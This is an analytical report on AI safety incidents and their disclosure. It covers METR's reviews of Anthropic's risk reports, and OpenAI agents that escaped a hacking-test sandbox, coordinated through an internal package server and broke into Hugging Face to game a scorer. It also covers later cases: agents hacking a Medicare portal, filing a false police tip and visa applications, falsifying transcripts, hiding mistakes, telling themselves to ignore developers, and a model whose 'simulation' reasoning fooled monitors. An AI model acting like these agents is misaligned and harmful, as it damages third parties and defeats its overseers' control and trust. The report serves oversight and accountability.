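METR has also checked Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little catastrophic risk. In these reviews, METR began with a document Anthropic wrote and asked for the evidence behind it.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to leave misaligned thoughts out of its written reasoning even when it still acts on them. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It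 revised parts of the risk report and later disclosed the issue in another model's system card.

Anthropic had this evidence but had not properly examined it. A survey of its staff's honest beliefs might have produced the same wrong answer, since the company corrected that answer only after looking again at how it had trained the model. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to compare their accounts with the company's. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

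METR found another error in the company's account of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave answers suggesting a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that, according to private correspondence, one of the five had never directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

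The wording of the survey was a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's title also told respondents that Anthropic was using it for a decision about its safety threshold, which METR thought might have nudged them towards lower answers. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show that the risk was very low.

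METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same model, METR similarly said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report, but METR had read them and said they did not greatly influence its conclusions.

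METR learned more about the danger of Opus 4.6 from experience after its release than from the redacted passages. Nobody has that kind of evidence for a model that Anthropic uses only internally. An evaluator would have to rely on Anthropic's own records, and METR found mistakes in its reviews of how the company had read or summarised them.

Private evidence also removed some of METR's worries. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report, and its answers led METR to drop three objections and soften another. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to complete hidden tasks had flaws in its method, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the report's other experiments.

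Anthropic could veto publication of either 2026 review. It did not, and the only change it got METR to make was to rephrase one minor point about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. If Anthropic had blocked a review, outsiders could have learned that METR had conducted it without learning what METR found.

### The gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates

Between August and October 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, which allows a closer comparison of what Anthropic published with what it knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate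 just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was barely wrong numerically, if at all. But a factor of two is roughly the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the private doubt was about whether the company had crossed it. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

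Unreleased models account for another difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, progress on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had accelerated to 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released and got 1.9. METR's figure is about 12% higher, a small gap compared with its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who relied on the system card would have had an out-of-date figure, but one within that interval.

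METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the exercise. Zvi Mowshowitz found little of this surprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems), he pointed out that people at the companies had been saying publicly for some time that progress was speeding up. Anthropic had also estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks earlier. If he is right, many outsiders had the warning but did not believe it. An independent evaluator can help with that too, since its agreement gives people a reason to believe company claims that might otherwise seem like advertising.

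METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers the main conclusions, but its usefulness is limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw logs, test scores and research data that another expert could have checked, but readers have only METR's judgement of them, which they cannot test. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but it does not explain why only one outside organisation should see the evidence.

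### Limits of voluntary access

Companies that agree to outside assessment can share more than they would publish, and an evaluator they trust can ask follow-up questions. METR found the problem with Anthropic's training and the missing survey answer this way. A public reporting form might have revealed neither, since Anthropic had given a wrong answer about the training and a misleading summary of the survey.

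But the companies choose whether to take part, and sometimes what the evaluator may see. In the exercise on acceleration, Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and kept some topics out of the staff interviews. A company that expects a bad result can refuse to take part, which is why Secure AI Now wants Congress to require these assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR on further assessments of their internal incidents, their control over agents and the acceleration of their research. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to admit embedded evaluators.

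Making these evaluations compulsory would not supply the people to do them. METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, but the assessment it published in November covered only Anthropic. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

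## The Hugging Face intrusion: warning signs a company held but did not understand

METR's reviews of Anthropic found evidence that the company held but had misread. OpenAI made a similar mistake in the summer of 2026, with worse results. AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen early signs of the problem more than six weeks before, but the company did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

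Two long accounts came out on 26 August. A technical report from OpenAI reconstructed the events and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems.

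The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could still install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own servers. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

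### Warnings from April to early July

The earliest trace in OpenAI's records is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and by 26 May some of them had also used it to reach the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

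On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

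Agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, until it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and unauthorised software additions, which suggested an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, switched to a rebuilt version on 6 July and told JFrog about the flaw. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the board existed or understand why agents' messages to each other mattered. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

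This is the clearest failure to pass a warning upwards. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the people in charge of the next response did not know about it. They therefore repaired a software flaw, a familiar job for a security team, but did nothing about the agents that were searching for such flaws and sharing what they found. Those agents soon found other flaws.

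### The attack and its discovery

Agents regained internet access early on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages on it. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

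On 10 July an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. On 11 July agents got into the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own code on 41 of these servers. The agents also copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

The attack weakened partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think some outside process probably ended the runs. OpenAI did not know at the time what the agents were doing. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

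On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were carrying out a separate attack. While investigating that alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part in the incident on 21 July.

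For several days, an outsider understood more about the attack than the developer did. Hugging Face knew someone had broken into its servers, while OpenAI had transcripts of the agents breaking in but had not read them. Neither company could identify the attacker until they compared their information.

### Why the published dates differ

Published accounts date the attack differently, mostly because they refer to different events. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune in late July, placed it in "early July". A month later, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) put the start of the main attack at 8 July, the day agents regained internet access. Wijk and colleagues start from the evaluation runs OpenAI launched on 7 July. They and OpenAI both date the break-in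 at Hugging Face itself to 11 July.

The origins of the intrusion also have several dates. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI staff traced them to 7 May, according to Forlini (2026). The technical report describes a failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May and the first message on 12 May. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face accounts during other training work on 13 and 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack.

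By the most useful dating, agents began preparing on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found out on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in and seven days after the last.

### Why the agents did it

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

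In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks appear impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They searched Hugging Face for information about this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

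The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. The investigators had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely.

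Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Many said they did so to help other agents, and some ran experiments to get results the others could use, even though this was likely to make them fail their own task.

The incident is strong evidence that a developer can lose track of its own agents. It is weaker evidence that agents will try to do great harm, since these were trying to get a passing score. However, they also collected credentials and access they had no specific use for, because these might help the group later. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If that result holds up, the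 incident is more relevant to models that companies test internally with safeguards off than to the products they sell. The incident is also consistent with METR's conclusion in May that agents could not hide a large rogue operation from an active investigation, because nobody was actively investigating this one until 19 July.

### What an honest executive would have said in early July

Suppose that on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a regulator had asked an OpenAI executive how likely the company's agents were to break into another company within a month. An honest executive would have asked the leaders of incident response. They would have said that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal service, and that a team had found the flaw, fixed it and told the vendor. They could not have warned about the message board, because they did not know about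 it. The executive might reasonably have given a low figure, such as 1 in 1,000.

OpenAI has not said what its most senior executives knew at the time, so this answer is an inference from its statements about the leaders of incident response. The decision to restart the evaluations that day supports the inference, since people who expected an escape would be unlikely to have approved the restart.

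Information about the warning signs was spread across several places, and most of it had not reached the people who would have answered a regulator. The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) obscures this by presenting the company as a single observer.

| Where the information was | What it showed | From | Days before public disclosure on 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
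| Logs and transcripts | Agents leaving each other messages | 12 May | 70 |
| An internal team | An agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | About 56 |
| Responders and on-call staff | A test run using the board and moving through the network | 27 June | 24 |
| Leaders of incident response | A takeover of Artifactory, without the board | 5 July | 16 |
| Staff investigating the July alert | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 1 |

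The size of the information gap therefore depends on who counts as the developer. Once OpenAI understood that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the public knew within about a day. But some OpenAI staff had seen agents on the board and on the internet eight weeks before the disclosure, and the company's records went back further. Outsiders learned about the missed warnings from OpenAI's technical report, three months after the internal team saw them.

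OpenAI's records also contained a more general warning that nobody had noticed. After the attack, the company used automated tools to review millions of past transcripts. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights the related finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one task, an agent meant to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The automated grader gave it a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely.

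Paying the executive for an honest estimate would have changed nothing, because the estimate of 1 in 1,000 was already honest. Asking more people might not have helped much either. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 employees, five who know about the message board put the chance at 10%, and the other 995 put it at 0.1%. The average is about 0.15% and the median is 0.1%, so the five high estimates barely show in either figure. A regulator would have done better to ask staff what they had seen, such as whether any agent had reached the internet without permission. Members of the internal team could have answered yes in late May. But no question to staff would have uncovered the trend in the training transcripts, because nobody had looked for it.

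The pattern is easier to see afterwards than it was at the time. The first message was only a request for a missing file, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack systems. A regulator who received the alert of 27 June might also have let the run continue. With all the logs, the regulator would have had the same trouble reading them as OpenAI did. Wijk and colleagues knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, but they still used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse six days of it.

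### What the outside investigators could check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and all but one of the transcripts they saw came from after the rebuild of Artifactory. The scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

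The account of who knew what inside OpenAI in May, June and early July comes entirely from OpenAI. It is credible in that it embarrasses the company, which had little reason to invent an internal team that saw the problem early. Outsiders cannot tell whether there were other warnings that OpenAI left out or has not found.

The evidence about the agents is better. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285 and supplied most of the rest after they pointed out that the collection was incomplete. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to mislead the scorer. Because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they took some time to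 notice, including overlooking a large amount of data. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and withheld some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they describe, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. But outsiders would need those training details to judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

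Forlini also points out that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents, any computer code, and the more alarming messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI did not respond to her question about the instructions. Other documents published on the same day fill some of these gaps. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the flaw specified for each task, and OpenAI quoted several real messages in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

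A more serious omission is that OpenAI does not explain whom the internal team told in late May, or why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Readers cannot tell whether someone dismissed the danger, had no authority to act, or never learned that other colleagues had seen the same thing, and each would call for a different remedy. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

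### OpenAI's explanation and its new rules

OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. The report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The blog post also lists weak escalation of early warnings, flaws in the agents' training and missing safeguards among the causes. OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place.

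OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may stop a run or approve its restart.

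Under the new 30-minute rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June run continue. It continued because they saw no need to stop it. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have prevented both.

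The rule only helps if someone rates an alert as severe, though. The responders of 27 June correctly worked out what the agents were doing but did not treat it as an emergency. The late-May warning came from people who noticed something odd, so OpenAI also needs staff to report what they see. OpenAI says the new escalation process will cover such reports as well as automated alerts.

OpenAI claims its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this attack and improving its review tools to recognise the same kinds of behaviour. The monitors may do less well on an incident that looks different.

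## Incidents reported weeks or months late: the Australian Medicare portal, false visa applications and others

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old transcripts for similar cases. They found several, some many months old, and took between three days and at least four weeks to tell the affected organisations. An incident can go unreported because the company has not yet examined the records that contain the evidence. The company holds private information in the strict sense only after it discovers the incident and before it tells an outsider.

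| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Affected party told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April 2026, exact dates not established | 24 July | 27 July, but one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth organisation breached | January 2026 | August | Not established | 9 September |
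| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: visa applications | 19 in August (year disputed), one in May | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | Not established | Weeks before the public, according to Reuters | Not established | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Google: three companies hacked | Earlier in 2026, exact dates not established | Not established | Not established | By late September |

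The least is known about Google's case. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* mentions only that Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending online. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age article that draws on emails and text messages the Australian government released on 23 November, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health institute but failed. It then turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files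 and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Someone may have found it earlier, so discovery took at most 55 days, and notice came at least 29 days after discovery. The two figures add up to the 84 days in the Tom's Hardware headline *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which is the count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Within a single time zone, the count is 83 days.

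OpenAI attributed the wait after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a fair reason to delay a full account of the agent's behaviour, but a weaker reason to delay a warning about the security flaw, which OpenAI could have reported first. The portal stayed online until 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

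The Australian government was also slow, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the last two weeks of the public's wait. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated its impact as low. On 18 September, a Services Australia official said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without the government's consent. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

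### Anthropic's four breaches

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had identified the company's first three breaches. The oldest had been in its records since April.

In each case, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model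 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth breach because the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. In that breach, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model had accidentally made its assigned task impossible and tried eight times to quit before looking for another way to finish it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found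 the same four breaches and no others as severe.

Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the three breaches, and later had to correct it. In July it called the breaches closer to operational failures than failures of alignment, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. A developer can publish both an early account and a corrected one. Organisations that need to secure their systems are better off getting the early account promptly, even if it is partly wrong, while the corrected one is worth waiting for when estimating how dangerous the models are.

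### The police tip and the visa applications

Anthropic later widened its search to less serious cases. On 18 July, during a test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 visited a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching a suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and did not mean to deceive anyone. A spam filter caught the tip before investigators saw it.

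Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so nearly 90% of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about it.

The visa case is harder to date. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US State Department on 8 October about 20 applications that one of its test models had submitted through a public form, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the opinion site PJ Media, dates the 19 to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις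 για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places them all in 2026. The accounts list August before May, which fits 2025 slightly better, but this is thin evidence. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary), the White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

Anthropic's report of 9 October covered other cases whose dates are not established. In one, Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation.

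### How much of each delay was private information

| Incident | Before discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | At most 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days |
| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days |
| 19 visa applications | About 13 months if in 2025, 1 to 2 months if in 2026 | 1 to 2½ weeks |

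In every case with dates firm enough to compare, except possibly Medicare, most of the delay came before the incident was discovered. Neither a duty to report known incidents nor a payment for honest answers would have shortened that part of the delay.

But the companies could have shortened the delay. Anthropic needed one day to find three breaches in records it already had, and it started looking only because another company had been caught. A legal deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers a reason to put off looking. A rule requiring them to read their logs within a set time would avoid this, though Anthropic's failed first search shows that a review can miss serious cases.

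The time between discovering an incident and reporting it depended more on the company's choices. Anthropic notified its first victims in three days, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to send an email about the Medicare incident. OpenAI also knew of other cases well before it published any. At the end of July, Reuters reported in a story carried by the news site CTech that OpenAI's review had already found more incidents, which one source described as limited in scope. OpenAI published its first list of additional incidents on 16 September, but it is unclear whether these were the ones Reuters had described.

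### OpenAI's six incidents and its deadlines

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the cases on that list, the earliest from the previous October. In two of them, models or groups of agents uploaded files to public hosting sites. In another, a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed keys to other people's services, and made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. Models also hid their mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.

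One case had no outside victim but bears more directly on loss of control. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it kept to track long tasks, including to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. No website owner or police department could have noticed this, so outsiders could learn of it only if OpenAI reported it.

Along with the list, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment staff review it. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think an incident should be public but are overruled. Complex cases that involve other organisations generally go on a slower track, and OpenAI promises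 an initial notice of these "as soon as possible".

The Medicare breach was missing from the 16 September list, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware suggests that the slower track explains this. If the 12-day limit had existed and applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, the public would have learned of it by 28 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. The exception gives victims time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but it also leaves OpenAI without a fixed deadline in many of the cases where its models have affected someone else. A separate deadline for telling the victim privately would solve most of this problem without helping attackers.

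### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI promised these rules only after outside researchers had exposed an incident. On 4 September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. If so, they knew about the incident while outsiders did not, and the public learned of it only because the agents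 had left traces on a site that anyone could read.

Other outsiders have found incidents in their own tests or by watching the internet. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI did. Outsiders can sometimes see what agents do on other people's systems, but not what happens inside a company's training runs.

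### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from sandboxes, hijacked websites or otherwise misbehaved. The total includes failed attempts. Axios concluded that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known", according to Tom's Hardware. Mother Jones reports that Axios' sources said most of the results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm.

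The number of episodes is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Axios' sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a small rate of misbehaviour would produce many episodes. Both figures are too vague to give a useful rate, which could be about 1% (10,000 episodes in 900,000 runs) or 45% (90,000 in 200,000). Even 90,000 episodes would be less than 0.01% of the billions of runs that OpenAI searched for its own review.

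Some of the tests were also designed to provoke misbehaviour. In two of Anthropic's evaluations, a model could not complete the task without escaping from its sandbox. Claude Opus 5.5, running without safeguards, tried to escape or tamper with the sandbox in 1.5% of runs. A company that ran such a test 100,000 times would record about 1,500 attempts, compared with none at a company that never ran it. By contrast, Anthropic's first review found breaches of real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Those runs were not designed to provoke escapes, but the model was trying to hack something in all of them.

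### What a count of incidents says about catastrophe

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them as well as on how dangerous its models are, as with METR's 44 incidents. Anthropic's total grew in the autumn largely because it searched more logs and included milder cases. An insurer or regulator that charged companies by the number of incidents they reported would therefore penalise those that looked hardest.

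Comparing different models on the same test is more informative. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could not be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This suggests an improvement, though the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. Anthropic says it is unsure how far the results apply to the real world.

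Experts also disagree about what the incidents have in common. Some told Axios, in *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), that the incidents stemmed from preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. If that is the whole explanation, better isolation would prevent most of them, and even many past incidents would be weak evidence about future models. Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented its four breaches, but it still considers the models' behaviour a serious fault. When its staff replayed parts of the Mythos 5 attack and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

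One finding from that transcript matters more for catastrophe risk than the number of breaches. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A failure like that could hide a much larger attack. Anthropic needed the transcript, the model and the monitor to discover this failure, and an outsider who knew only that there had been four breaches could not have inferred it.

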